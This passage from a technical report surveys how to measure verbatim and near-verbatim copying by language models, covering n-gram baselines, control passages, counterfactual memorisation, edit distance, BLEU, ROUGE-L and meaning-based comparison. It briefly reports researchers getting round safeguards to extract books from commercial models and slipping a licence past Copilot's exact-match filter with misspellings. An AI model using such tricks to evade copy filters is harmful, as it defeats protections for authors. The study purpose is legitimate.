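English is predictable enough that 1 to 1.3 bits per character is a reasonable assumption for h. Aerni and colleagues searched a corpus of about ten trillion characters. The base-2 logarithm of ten trillion is 43.2, and dividing that by h gives 33 to 43 characters as the length beyond which chance copies become rare. For a single news article of 3,000 characters, the same calculation gives only 9 to 12. Churnalism.com scored each article separately, so a minimum of 15 characters was workable there.

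Making the corpus ten times larger raises the minimum by only about three characters. The length of the submitted text also matters, because the formula applies to a single run and an answer of 2,000 characters contains nearly 2,000 runs. Allowing for all of them raises the range to between 42 and 54 characters.

The table applies the formula to three minimum lengths, with the corpus again at ten trillion characters.

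| Minimum match length | Expected chance copies of one run, at 1 bit per character | At 1.3 bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 15 characters | 305 million | 13 million |
| 50 characters | 0.009 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 tokens (150 to 200 characters) | effectively none | effectively none |

A 15-character match with a web corpus is therefore worthless as evidence, but chance alone cannot explain a 50-token match. The 50-character row depends heavily on the assumed value of h. A 2,000-character answer would contain on average about 17 chance matches if h is 1 bit per character, but only 0.0005 if h is 1.3 bits.

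### Checking the estimate, and where it fails

A language model's prediction errors give an upper limit on h, since a better model would find the same text more predictable. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, trained models of various sizes on Polish texts printed before 1918 and tested them on documents left out of training. The standard models needed between 1.58 and 1.25 bits per byte, and the largest did best. The curve Kocur fitted to the results levels off at the equivalent of about 1.06 bits per byte. Accented Polish letters take two bytes each, so the figures per character are slightly higher. The range of 1 to 1.3 looks about right, although old Polish is only indirect evidence about modern English.

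Even with the right average number of bits per character, the formula fails for stock phrases. "In the early hours of the morning" has 33 characters. At 1 bit per character, it should occur by chance about once in nine billion characters, and at 1.3 bits about once in eight trillion. Nicholls found it more than 20 times in a month of news. Even if the articles averaged 5,000 characters each, that month's news would total less than a billion characters.

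The formula treats all strings of a given length as equally likely, but writers use a few of them far more often than the rest. Suppose one phrase accounts for one in every thousand runs of text and all the other runs are unique. Two runs picked at random will then be identical one time in a million, however much information the average run carries. Most coincidental matches come from the most common phrases, so the average information per run doesn't show how often to expect them.

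Kocur also measured directly how often human writing repeats other human writing, by comparing test documents with training texts totalling 6.69 billion tokens. Kocur removed near-identical documents, then excluded any test document that had half or more of its five-word runs in the training texts. In the remaining test documents, 11.0 per cent of the 13-token runs and 1.0 per cent of the 50-token runs still occurred in the training texts.

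Thirteen of these tokens make about 44 bytes. At 1 bit per byte, the formula predicts that fewer than 0.2 per cent of 13-token runs would recur by chance in a corpus of that size, and essentially none of the 50-token runs. The excess must come from reprints, quotations and set phrases. Of the 8,192 passages that Kocur examined, each 1,024 tokens long, 83 per cent shared at least one 13-token run with the training texts and 21 per cent shared a 50-token run.

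A 50-token match in a chatbot's answer is thus good evidence that the words share an origin with the matched page, but people produce such matches too. The 1.0 per cent figure is for old Polish print, so it can't simply be subtracted from a chatbot's score. A baseline has to come from the same kind of writing as the answers, like the human-written Reddit posts that Aerni and colleagues used.

### Comparing each text with an unrelated one

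One way to measure chance overlap is to run the same test on two unrelated texts. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of why recent research papers use "rather than" so often. They gave three of OpenAI's GPT models the titles and abstracts of 400 real papers on language technology and asked for a complete paper each time. Half of the real papers were from 2019 and were probably in the models' training data, and the other half were from 2026.

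The team then looked for 13-word runs that a model's paper shared with the body of the original, leaving out any run that also appeared in the abstract. As a baseline for chance, they compared each model's paper with a different original from the same group. They found no shared 13-word runs in these comparisons, whereas the overlap with the matching originals was between 0.01 and 0.27 per cent, depending on the model and the year.

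That is more than the baseline, so something other than chance produced the matches. The longest matches were entries from standard reference lists, a widely reported table of dataset statistics, and the titles of the original papers, which were in the prompt. GPT-4o had the most overlap, probably because it stayed close to the abstract. The published PDFs broke and hyphenated the abstract's lines differently, so the filter for prompt text missed some of the matching text.

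The results for 2019 and 2026 were similar, so the team concluded that the models had not reproduced the older papers. This is convincing for the 400 originals, but the test compared each model-written paper with only one original and would have missed a paragraph memorised from another article.

### Passages from before and after training

A stricter comparison uses text written after the model's training data ended, which the model cannot have memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Ai2's OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in its training data, and on 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. The test was whether the model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, continued it word for word.

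| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate for the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54 per cent | 1.84 per cent |
| 50 tokens | 0.74 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

With ten tokens, the control rate was about a quarter of the 7.54 per cent rate for training passages. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54 per cent to memorisation. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

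Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test for individual passages. They calculate the probability that the model will produce the correct continuation, do the same for N controls, and work out:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that hardly any unseen passages are as easy for the model to continue as the one being tested. With 5,000 controls, the lowest possible value is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02 per cent. The team allowed one false alarm in a thousand and subtracted the false alarms from the results. They could then show memorisation for 2.64 per cent of the training passages with 50-token continuations, but only 1.06 per cent with 10-token ones, even though the shorter continuations had produced ten times as many exact matches.

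The test also handles text supplied in the prompt. A chatbot told to repeat a passage will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones equally well, so the comparison showed no sign of memorisation.

Specially designed prompts can have the same effect less obviously. Earlier researchers had used a computer search to find a short prompt that made a model produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Meta's Llama 2 13B. They then got the model to produce a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

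Good controls are hard to find. For *The Hunger Games*, the team used a recent book in the same series, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Those lines are old and very probably in the training data, so the team removed them. The Sherlock Holmes stories have no exact control, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead. Recent mysteries by other writers could stand in, but the comparison would be looser.

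### Completing text that was supposedly absent

A date showing that a text was written after the training data was collected is better evidence that a model has not seen it than a search of the data that finds no match. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed the limits of searching in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models, deleted the text those models had memorised from the training data, and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete some of the deleted text verbatim.

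Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The team gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document, and for 151,598 documents it produced the next 25 exactly. They then removed every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still complete about 40 per cent of the removed sequences.

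The team next removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. About 1 per cent of the completions remained. Many of these continued a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can do without having seen that particular list.

Most of the 40 per cent therefore depended on related text that the exact search had left behind. The team searched the original data for passages similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-copies every time. They found no distinctive passage that a model had composed independently. The experiments mostly show that an n-gram search can miss text that is present in a slightly different form, not that models reproduce text they have never encountered, as the paper's title could suggest.

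A developer could exploit this. The team took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They replaced tokens at random positions in some versions and switched letters between capitals and lower case in others. No damaged version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After further training on the damaged versions alone, many of the models could complete the original text. In one test, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, recovered the text from versions in which every second token had been replaced.

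Some researchers took such results to mean that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies had contaminated the supposedly unseen text, which is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found. For overlap scores, the result mainly makes a non-match weaker evidence against memorisation, because a model may have learned a passage from an altered copy even if its answer matches nothing in its published training data.

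### Training with and without a passage

The ideal control is the same model trained without the passage in question. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate the definition, which in words is:

memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

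The averages cover many models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Suppose a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". If models that never saw that sentence give the same answer, the difference is close to zero, and the model has merely learned that John Doe is a common placeholder name.

This method takes a lot of computation. To test 50 passages on a small model of 124 million parameters, Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 extra models, each leaving out one passage. They propose another test that needs no retraining. It compares the probability of an ending after its own opening with its average probability after many other openings from the training data. "United States of America" is fairly likely after all sorts of openings, so producing it is weak evidence that a model has memorised any particular sentence.

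By this test, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that a standard method labelled memorised had endings that were simply common. About 40 per cent of the sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed the test, although each occurred only once in the training data. The test that needs less compute is an approximation, and its results correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71 across the 50 passages. Those passages all ended in names, which are much shorter than a copied paragraph.

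*TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, describes a different way to reduce the computation, which is to split the training data in half and train one model on each half with the same recipe. Each passage is then new to exactly one model, so a single pair of models gives an estimate for every passage. The estimates are right on average but noisy, because they also depend on how the data happened to be split and on randomness in training.

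*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test than the counterfactual one. During training, a model gets better at predicting even passages it hasn't seen, so the paper counts a passage as memorised only once the model predicts it better than a model trained without that passage ever does. The resulting score can never exceed the counterfactual score.

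The results of all these methods depend on what the researcher removes from the training data. If a song's chorus appears on thousands of web pages, removing one page will hardly change the model, so the counterfactual memorisation of that page is close to zero even if the model can recite the chorus perfectly. To find out what the model learned from the song, a developer would have to remove every copy before retraining, including copies with a misheard word or a missing line.

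## Copies with small changes

A song lyric with one misheard word is still a copy, but an exact matcher may miss the words on either side of the mistake.

### One changed word in ten

Suppose an editor goes through a long copied text and changes each word with probability p, independently of the others. Let q = 1 − p be the chance that a word survives. For an unchanged run to be exactly k words long, all k words must survive and the words on either side must both change, which has probability p² × q^k. A given word could occupy any of the k positions in that run, so its chance of lying in an unchanged run of exactly k words is k × p² × q^k. Adding this up for every k from the minimum match length n upwards gives:

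expected share of words in unchanged runs of at least n words = q^n × (n × p + q)

| Minimum match length | 2 per cent of words changed | 10 per cent changed | 20 per cent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 98 per cent | 83 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 7 words | 97 per cent | 77 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 13 words | 95 per cent | 56 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 50 words | 72 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

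In the middle column, the editor has left nine in ten words unchanged. A matcher with a five-word minimum still counts most of them, while one with a 50-word minimum finds almost nothing. Churnalism.com's first setting of 15 characters, or about three words, would have counted roughly 87 per cent of the words, so a reporter's light editing hardly mattered. A large corpus needs a longer minimum, which makes it much easier for editing to break up the matches.

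Real edits don't fall at random. A reporter who rewrites the first paragraph and pastes in the rest leaves much longer runs than the formula predicts. Evenly spaced edits prevent long runs, and changing every nth word brings the score to zero, as in Nicholls's example of ten-word runs. With a 50-word minimum, this means changing only 2 per cent of the words. The same number of changes made at random would leave a score of 72 per cent.

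### Blocking exact matches

A language model can produce evenly spaced changes without anyone asking for them. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, using a filter that blocked exact copying. The filter stored the ten-token runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, the training data of the GPT-Neo models. Whenever a model was about to complete one of those runs, the filter removed the final token from the options and the model continued with a different one.

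The filter made memorised output much less similar to the training text, but some close copies got through. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued the memorised passage. In some outputs, the filter changed only about one token in ten. A matcher with a ten-token minimum would score such a passage at or near zero, although a reader would see at once that it was copied. Many of these close copies were lists of numbers, so they overstate the problem for ordinary prose.

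GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar filter at the time, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues got Copilot to produce a standard software licence with a misspelling and a few changed capitals, and these changes were enough to get the text past the filter.

### Looser comparisons

The simplest repair is to normalise both texts before comparing them, as SuperFastMatch did with capitals, spaces and punctuation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, compared the output of commercial models with whole books. They converted quotation marks, dashes and ellipses to standard forms, removed the underscores that marked italics in their copies of the books, and lowercased everything. This adds almost no false matches, because two unrelated paragraphs don't become identical when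 both lose their capitals. The risk of false matches rises with the amount of text the program discards. If it also deleted digits, two weather reports with different temperatures might match in full.

Unlike normalisation, edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, can handle a changed word. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The simpler Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts differ, so one inserted word can cause mismatches at every later position. If a reporter adds "now" after "The council will" in the twelve-word council press release, the Levenshtein distance is one, but nine of the first twelve positions no longer match.

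The number of edits allowed has to suit the length of the passage. Five substitutions leave 90 per cent of a 50-token passage intact but only half of a ten-token one, so many ordinary phrases of that length would count as matches. Edit distance also needs a source to compare with, which is hard to find when it could be anywhere in trillions of tokens. The exact indexes described earlier aren't built to find inexact matches. Barmina and colleagues mention a newer search tool, SoftMatcha 2, that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words.

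ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. Small edits therefore barely lower the score, but common words raise it. "The band will play in the park on Sunday for charity" is unrelated to the council's press release, but both contain "the", "will", "the", "on" and "for" in that order. That is five of the release's twelve words, or 42 per cent.

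Such a short example exaggerates the effect. For longer passages, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) puts the ROUGE-L score of unrelated texts at about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model with no memory of a passage would score about that. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models trained with a method meant to prevent memorisation, reports about the same score even for passages repeated up to 128 times in the training data.

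ROUGE-L can also be calculated with different denominators. Both of those reports divide by the length of the original, which makes the score a loose kind of source share. Chen and colleagues divide once by the length of the original and once by the length of the output, then take the geometric mean. The fifteen-word sentence about angry residents from the start of this report shares nine words with the press release, so it scores 75 per cent by the first method and 67 per cent by the second.

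Researchers choose their own cut-offs too. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40 per cent of 30 well-known riddles and counted a completion as near-verbatim if ROUGE-L was at least 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did this for 43 per cent of the riddles. Qwen3.5 397B wrote close paraphrases of many riddles but passed the cut-off on only one.

BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, gives less credit for scattered common words. It calculates the fractions of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the original, takes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the original. Changing "close" to "shut" in the press release leaves 11 of 12 words, 9 of 11 pairs, 7 of 10 triples and 5 of 9 runs of four matching, which gives a BLEU score of 0.73. The sentence about the band shares no pair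 of words with the release, so it scores zero.

| Comparison with the press release | "Shut" for "close" | The band in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Source share, ten-word minimum | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Source share, five-word minimum | 67 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 8 |
| ROUGE-L, divided by the release's length | 92 per cent | 42 per cent |
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0 |

Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorised if its BLEU score was above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. This method found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching. They warned that it could count too many passages or too few, and that a human judge might not recognise every counted passage as a copy.

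A few changed words can put a copy below the threshold. The council sentence just misses it with one changed word. A 50-word passage passes with four well-separated substitutions (0.79) and fails with five (0.73). A 20-token passage, the length that *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, passes with one substitution in the middle and fails with two well-separated ones.

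The 0.75 threshold can produce false matches in computer code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applied it to functions, the short named blocks that make up a program, and ran the same test on a reference model as a control. The reference model also produced near-verbatim matches, for up to 4.3 per cent of functions in Rust code. Some of these may be boilerplate that any competent model would write. Others may be real matches, since the reference model's own training data could have contained nearly identical code. In one set of Python functions, only 0.5 per cent had a near-verbatim match from the model under test and none from the reference model.

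### Joining matches across gaps

Ahmed and colleagues needed a score for outputs tens of thousands of words long, where a model might reproduce pages of a novel with a different word here and there. Their score, near-verbatim recall, starts from exact matches and joins those separated by small gaps. It works in six steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then search the text before it and the text after it in the same way, and so on. This gives a list of identical blocks in the same order in both texts.
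2. Join neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in each text, and the two gaps differ in length by at most one word.
3. Discard every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join the remaining blocks if the gap is at most ten words in each text, and the two gaps differ by at most three.
5. Discard every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
6. Add up the matching words and divide by the number of words in the book.

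This gives a source share with some tolerance for edits. The words in the gaps never count, even after the program joins the blocks on either side.

Suppose a model's output shares five runs of words with a 1,000-word story, and the gaps between the runs are the same length in both texts.

| Identical run | Length | Gap before the next run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 words | 1 word |
| B | 15 words | 6 words |
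| C | 50 words | 8 words |
| D | 12 words | 3 words |
| E | 70 words | none |

The first round joins A and B into a block with 55 matching words, and discards D because it has only 12. The second round joins that block to C across the six-word gap, making a block with 105 matching words. It can't join C to E because, without D, the gap between them is 23 words. E has only 70 words, so the last filter removes it. Near-verbatim recall is 105 out of 1,000, or 10.5 per cent.

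The method leaves out 82 of the 187 identical words in the five runs. Plain exact matching with a minimum of 38 words, roughly the 50 tokens that many researchers use, would have counted A, C and E, for a total of 160. Near-verbatim recall allows small edits but requires much longer passages, so it can count fewer words than exact matching. If C had been 44 words long, the joined block would have had 99 words and the score would have been zero.

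The method does much better than exact matching when the changes are small and frequent. If a model copied a whole novel and changed one word in ten at random, exact matching with a 50-word minimum would find 3 per cent of it. Nearly all the gaps would be one or two words long, so near-verbatim recall would be close to 90 per cent.

Ahmed and colleagues chose strict settings because they would rather miss some copying than count a coincidence. They illustrate this with a passage of *Frankenstein* that a model reproduced in six runs of words identical to the book's. Joined together, the runs have 141 matching words, or 150 with the book's words in the gaps. Slightly shorter runs would not have been counted at all. The method can also miss text that a model reproduces in the wrong order, for the same reason that a diff program misses a paragraph that a reporter has moved.

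A 100-word minimum doesn't work for short answers, because a chatbot could copy 90 words perfectly and score zero. Barmina and colleagues therefore made the minimum depend on the length of the output. For a 100-word output, the first filter keeps blocks of at least 15 words, and the second keeps those of at least 35. For a twelve-word output, the minimums are two and four words, which are short enough to let in chance matches. In the same study, sentences that weren't in the training data still shared a run of about seven tokens with it on average.

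Barmina and colleagues also divide by the length of the output, so their version is a kind of output share, averaged over the matching documents. For Olmo 3, this share was 0.9 per cent when the prompts came from the openings of training documents and 2.5 per cent with no prompt. These figures can't be compared with the percentages for whole books below, although both go by the same name.

### *Harry Potter* and other books

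Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 a few words from the beginning of a book and then kept asking for more. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, near-verbatim recall was 76.8 per cent for Gemini and 70.3 per cent for Grok. (The word counts in the paper's appendix give 74.0 and 69.0 per cent.) The longest block was 9,070 words for Gemini and 6,337 for Grok. For the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first circumvented safeguards.

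Most pairs of book and model scored 10 per cent or less. The appendix lists 24 pairs for Gemini and Grok, covering twelve books. Only three scored higher: the two for *Harry Potter* and Grok's 14.8 per cent of *The Great Gatsby*. Five pairs scored zero. The team chose mostly books that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised heavily, according to an earlier study, so a random selection of novels would probably score lower.

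A low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. The matching text can also be most of what the model wrote. Gemini reproduced 5.2 per cent of *The Hobbit*, but it wrote 5,721 words before the run ended, and 4,921 of them matched the book, an output share of 86 per cent.

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the results don't show which model had memorised more. The team chose Gemini's settings by trying several on *Harry Potter* and keeping the ones that scored highest, but other settings sometimes scored higher on other books.

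As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended. No model continued its opening closely enough to pass an initial test, so the team never scored a long output against it. The control therefore provides little evidence about whether joining blocks creates false matches. The runs that scored zero are better evidence. In one of them, Grok wrote 26,454 words when asked to continue Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and no block of 100 matching words survived the filters. If the method often pieced together long matches from scattered phrases, an output of that length should have contained some.

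### The probability of a near copy

Near-verbatim recall scores text that a model has already written. With access to the weights, researchers can instead calculate how likely a model is to write a near copy. The probability of an exact copy is easy to calculate because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A near copy requires adding up the probabilities of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substituted tokens.

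Nearly all of those variants are gibberish that the model would never produce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, search only for the likely ones. Their program extends a passage one token at a time, keeping the 20 most probable continuations at each step. It ends with up to 800 candidates, discards those more than five edits from the original, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound on the chance of a near copy, because the search may have dropped some. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 answers, while a reliable estimate from random answers could take about 100,000 of them.

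One passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much a test for exact copies can miss. Given the preceding text, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the passage exactly. The most likely continuation, at 14.8 per cent, was a near copy, so a test that always took the most likely token would have recorded a failure. The exact copy and all the near copies that the search found had a combined probability of at least 71.6 per cent.

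Some passages had no chance of being reproduced exactly. The software picked each token from the model's 40 most likely options, so an exact copy was impossible if any token of the original fell outside the top 40. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* had less than a one in a thousand chance of exact reproduction but at least that chance of reproduction within five edits. For 1,289 of them, the chance of exact reproduction was zero. In the most extreme cases, such passages had a more than 85 per cent chance of reproduction within five edits.

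Some of these edits are trivial. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, "money— that" instead of "money—that", and the near copy had a probability of 77.7 per cent. More thorough normalisation would have made it an exact match. Cooper and colleagues also found differences in spelling and minor variations in syntax.

They ran the same kind of test on OLMo 2 32B with 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The first row of the table shows the results when the model always picks the most likely token. The second counts passages that have at least a one in a thousand chance of being generated when the model picks tokens randomly.

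| Choice of tokens | Exact copy | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely | 0.61 per cent | 1.62 per cent |
| Random | 1.42 per cent | 2.57 per cent |

Allowing five edits raised both rates considerably. For 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero with any number of edits up to five. At this length, the looser test found many more copies while adding almost no false matches. This doesn't hold for ten-token continuations, where even exact matching had produced many false matches.

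In their later work on control passages, Cooper and colleagues point out that if near copies count as matches, the unseen passages must have no near copies in the training data either. They also found that, with up to 100,000 attempts per passage, Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly produce exact copies of passages covering 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, and copies within five edits of passages covering 18.7 per cent.

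Bigger models had many more passages that only the looser test could find. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number rose from 76 with Llama 2 7B to 1,606 with the 70B model. This may be because the training data contained several editions of the novel. If so, a near copy of one edition could be an exact copy of another, and a reference corpus with only the first edition would not reveal the exact match.

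## Paraphrase and copied content

Tolerance for small edits is no help when a writer has changed nearly every word. Suppose a port's press release contains this invented sentence: "The harbour authority will ban cruise ships from the old port next summer after engineers found deep cracks in the eastern sea wall." A newspaper might print any of three versions:

- Light edit: "The harbour authority will bar cruise ships from the old port next summer after engineers discovered deep cracks in the eastern sea wall."
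- Full paraphrase: "Port officials are to keep liners out of the historic docks next summer because a survey has revealed serious fractures in the barrier to the east."
- Retelling of the facts: "Engineers have found cracks in the eastern sea wall. Cruise ships will therefore have to avoid the old port next summer, the harbour authority said."

The table shows how many of each version's word n-grams also occur in the original.

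| Version | 3-grams in the original | 7-grams in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 15 of 21 (71 per cent) | 5 of 17 (29 per cent) |
| Full paraphrase | 0 of 24 | 0 of 20 |
| Retelling | 8 of 23 (35 per cent) | 0 of 19 |

The paraphrase follows the release clause by clause and scores zero. Churnalism.com would find no match in it, even with the site's first minimum of 15 characters. The retelling could come from a reporter who never saw the release and rang the harbour authority instead, yet it shares a third of its 3-grams with the original, because anyone covering the story would write "the old port" and "the eastern sea wall". The 3-gram score therefore ranks these two versions the wrong way round, and the 7-gram score is the same for both.

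### How journalists rewrite agency copy

Newspapers rewrite news agency copy like this every day, with permission. *METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) compared stories in nine British daily newspapers with copy from the Press Association, an agency to which all nine subscribed. In one example, the agency's "drink-driver who ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler" became a tabloid's "DRUNK driver who ploughed into the Queen Mother's limo". The rest of the sentence, about a fine and a driving ban, changed less. The tabloid's full sentence shares 6 of its 17 3-grams with the agency's version, and none of its 13 7-grams.

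The METER corpus contains 772 agency texts and 944 newspaper articles from July 1999 to June 2000, mostly court reports with some show business stories. Trained journalists judged whether each newspaper article came wholly from agency copy (300 articles), partly from it (438) or not at all (206).

The researchers then tested whether a program could reproduce these judgements for the 769 court reports. It measured how similar each report was to the agency's copy on the same case, and a classifier used the result to predict the journalists' label. The table gives the F1 score for each label, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the program's predictions of a label that were right with the share of that label's true cases that it found.

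| Measure of similarity | Wholly derived | Partly derived | Not derived | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline from the size of each group) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Shared 3-grams | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Shared single words | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Sentence alignment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Best combination | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Sentence alignment pairs each newspaper sentence with up to three agency sentences. It counts shared runs of two or more words, words with the same stem, and synonyms, so it can detect some rewriting that an n-gram test misses. It was the best single measure for stories that came wholly from the agency. In separating only those stories from stories that used no agency copy, alignment reached an average F1 of 0.93. Partly derived stories were much harder to classify.

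Single words worked better than 3-grams, and results got worse as the n-grams grew longer. Clough and colleagues suggest this is because independent reports of the same case share runs of three or more words by coincidence, for example when they quote the same witness, and because journalists who reuse copy nearly always vary it.

The program could use single words because the agency texts covering the case had already been identified. A search of a large reference corpus needs long matches, and rewriting destroys those first. A paraphrase is therefore easiest to detect when the likely source is already known.

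The METER labels also depend on a journalist's opinion about where a story came from. A later corpus avoids this problem because its creators told the writers how to copy. Nineteen computer science students at Sheffield University each answered five short questions. They copied one answer from Wikipedia, lightly revised Wikipedia text for another, and heavily rewrote it for a third. They wrote the other two from lecture notes or textbooks, without looking at Wikipedia. This produced 19 answers at each level of copying and 38 independent ones. The researchers had tried finer levels in a pilot, but the participants found them hard to tell apart.

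The independent answers are as useful as the copied ones because they show how much wording people share when they answer the same question. The copying is somewhat artificial, since students who are told to rewrite a page have no reason to hide that they copied it.

### The press releases that matching cannot find

Golitsynskiy (2013), in *Computational Methods Applied to Mass Communication Research*, searched news articles for long passages identical to those in press releases. Comparing 6,171 releases with 48,664 related articles produced 1,643 pairs in which the article had apparently used the release. These pairs involve at most 27 per cent of the releases, and fewer if any release appears in more than one pair.

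Golitsynskiy concluded that the problem might be less severe than earlier research had suggested, but warned that newspapers could be paraphrasing releases, which the search would not detect. Studying the 1,643 pairs more closely can't settle the question, because the search missed every article that paraphrased its release throughout. Nicholls's very low figure for press releases has the same weakness, and that study's collection also has gaps.

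The thesis also describes a corporation that wrote statements and got elected officials to repeat them. The media then reported the statements as ordinary news. Exact matching can reveal this influence when officials keep the wording, but it would have missed the same influence if they had paraphrased the statements.

### Four ways to compare meaning

Researchers have several methods for comparing texts that share few words. All of them use a trained model in place of the matcher.

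The first is embedding similarity. An embedding model takes a text and produces a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. A program then compares two vectors, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Because each text becomes a single vector, the score can't show which passage matched, and two texts on the same subject may score highly even if they make different claims.

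BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts. A language model produces a vector for every token, taking its context into account, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The program pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages:

P = average, over tokens in the output, of the highest cosine similarity with any token in the reference

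R = average, over tokens in the reference, of the highest cosine similarity with any token in the output

BERTScore F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

"Liners" can therefore match "cruise ships" fairly well. But a small, crucial change may barely affect the average. If an article says that the authority will *not* ban cruise ships, nearly every token still has a close match in the release.

A trained paraphrase detector estimates the probability that two sentences mean the same thing. It learns from pairs that people have labelled, such as the almost 6,000 pairs of news sentences in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. The labels record whether the meanings agree, not whether one writer copied the other, so if two reporters independently write that a minister has resigned, their sentences count as paraphrases. A related tool, the entailment classifier, takes two texts in a fixed order and predicts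 whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The fourth method uses another language model as a judge. The model receives both texts and a written definition of copying, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It can consider plot or structure, which the other methods largely ignore, but its verdict depends on how it interprets the definition.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested this dependence with nine models that labelled online comments as toxic or acceptable. Extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8 per cent of the models' initial errors. Supplying a definition written for a different task shifted the labels but not the models' reported confidence. Toxicity is a different subject from copying, but "substantially similar" is at least as open to interpretation, so a judge's reported confidence is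 poor evidence that it applied the intended test.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | two texts, each turned into one vector | a cosine, usually between 0 and 1 | a shared subject looks like shared content |
| BERTScore | two texts, with one vector per token | an average similarity | a reversed meaning barely lowers the score |
| Paraphrase detector | two sentences | a probability that they mean the same | independent reports of one fact count as paraphrases |
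| Model as judge | two texts and written criteria | a verdict with reasons | the judge applies its own idea of copying |

### Ninety-nine per cent similar

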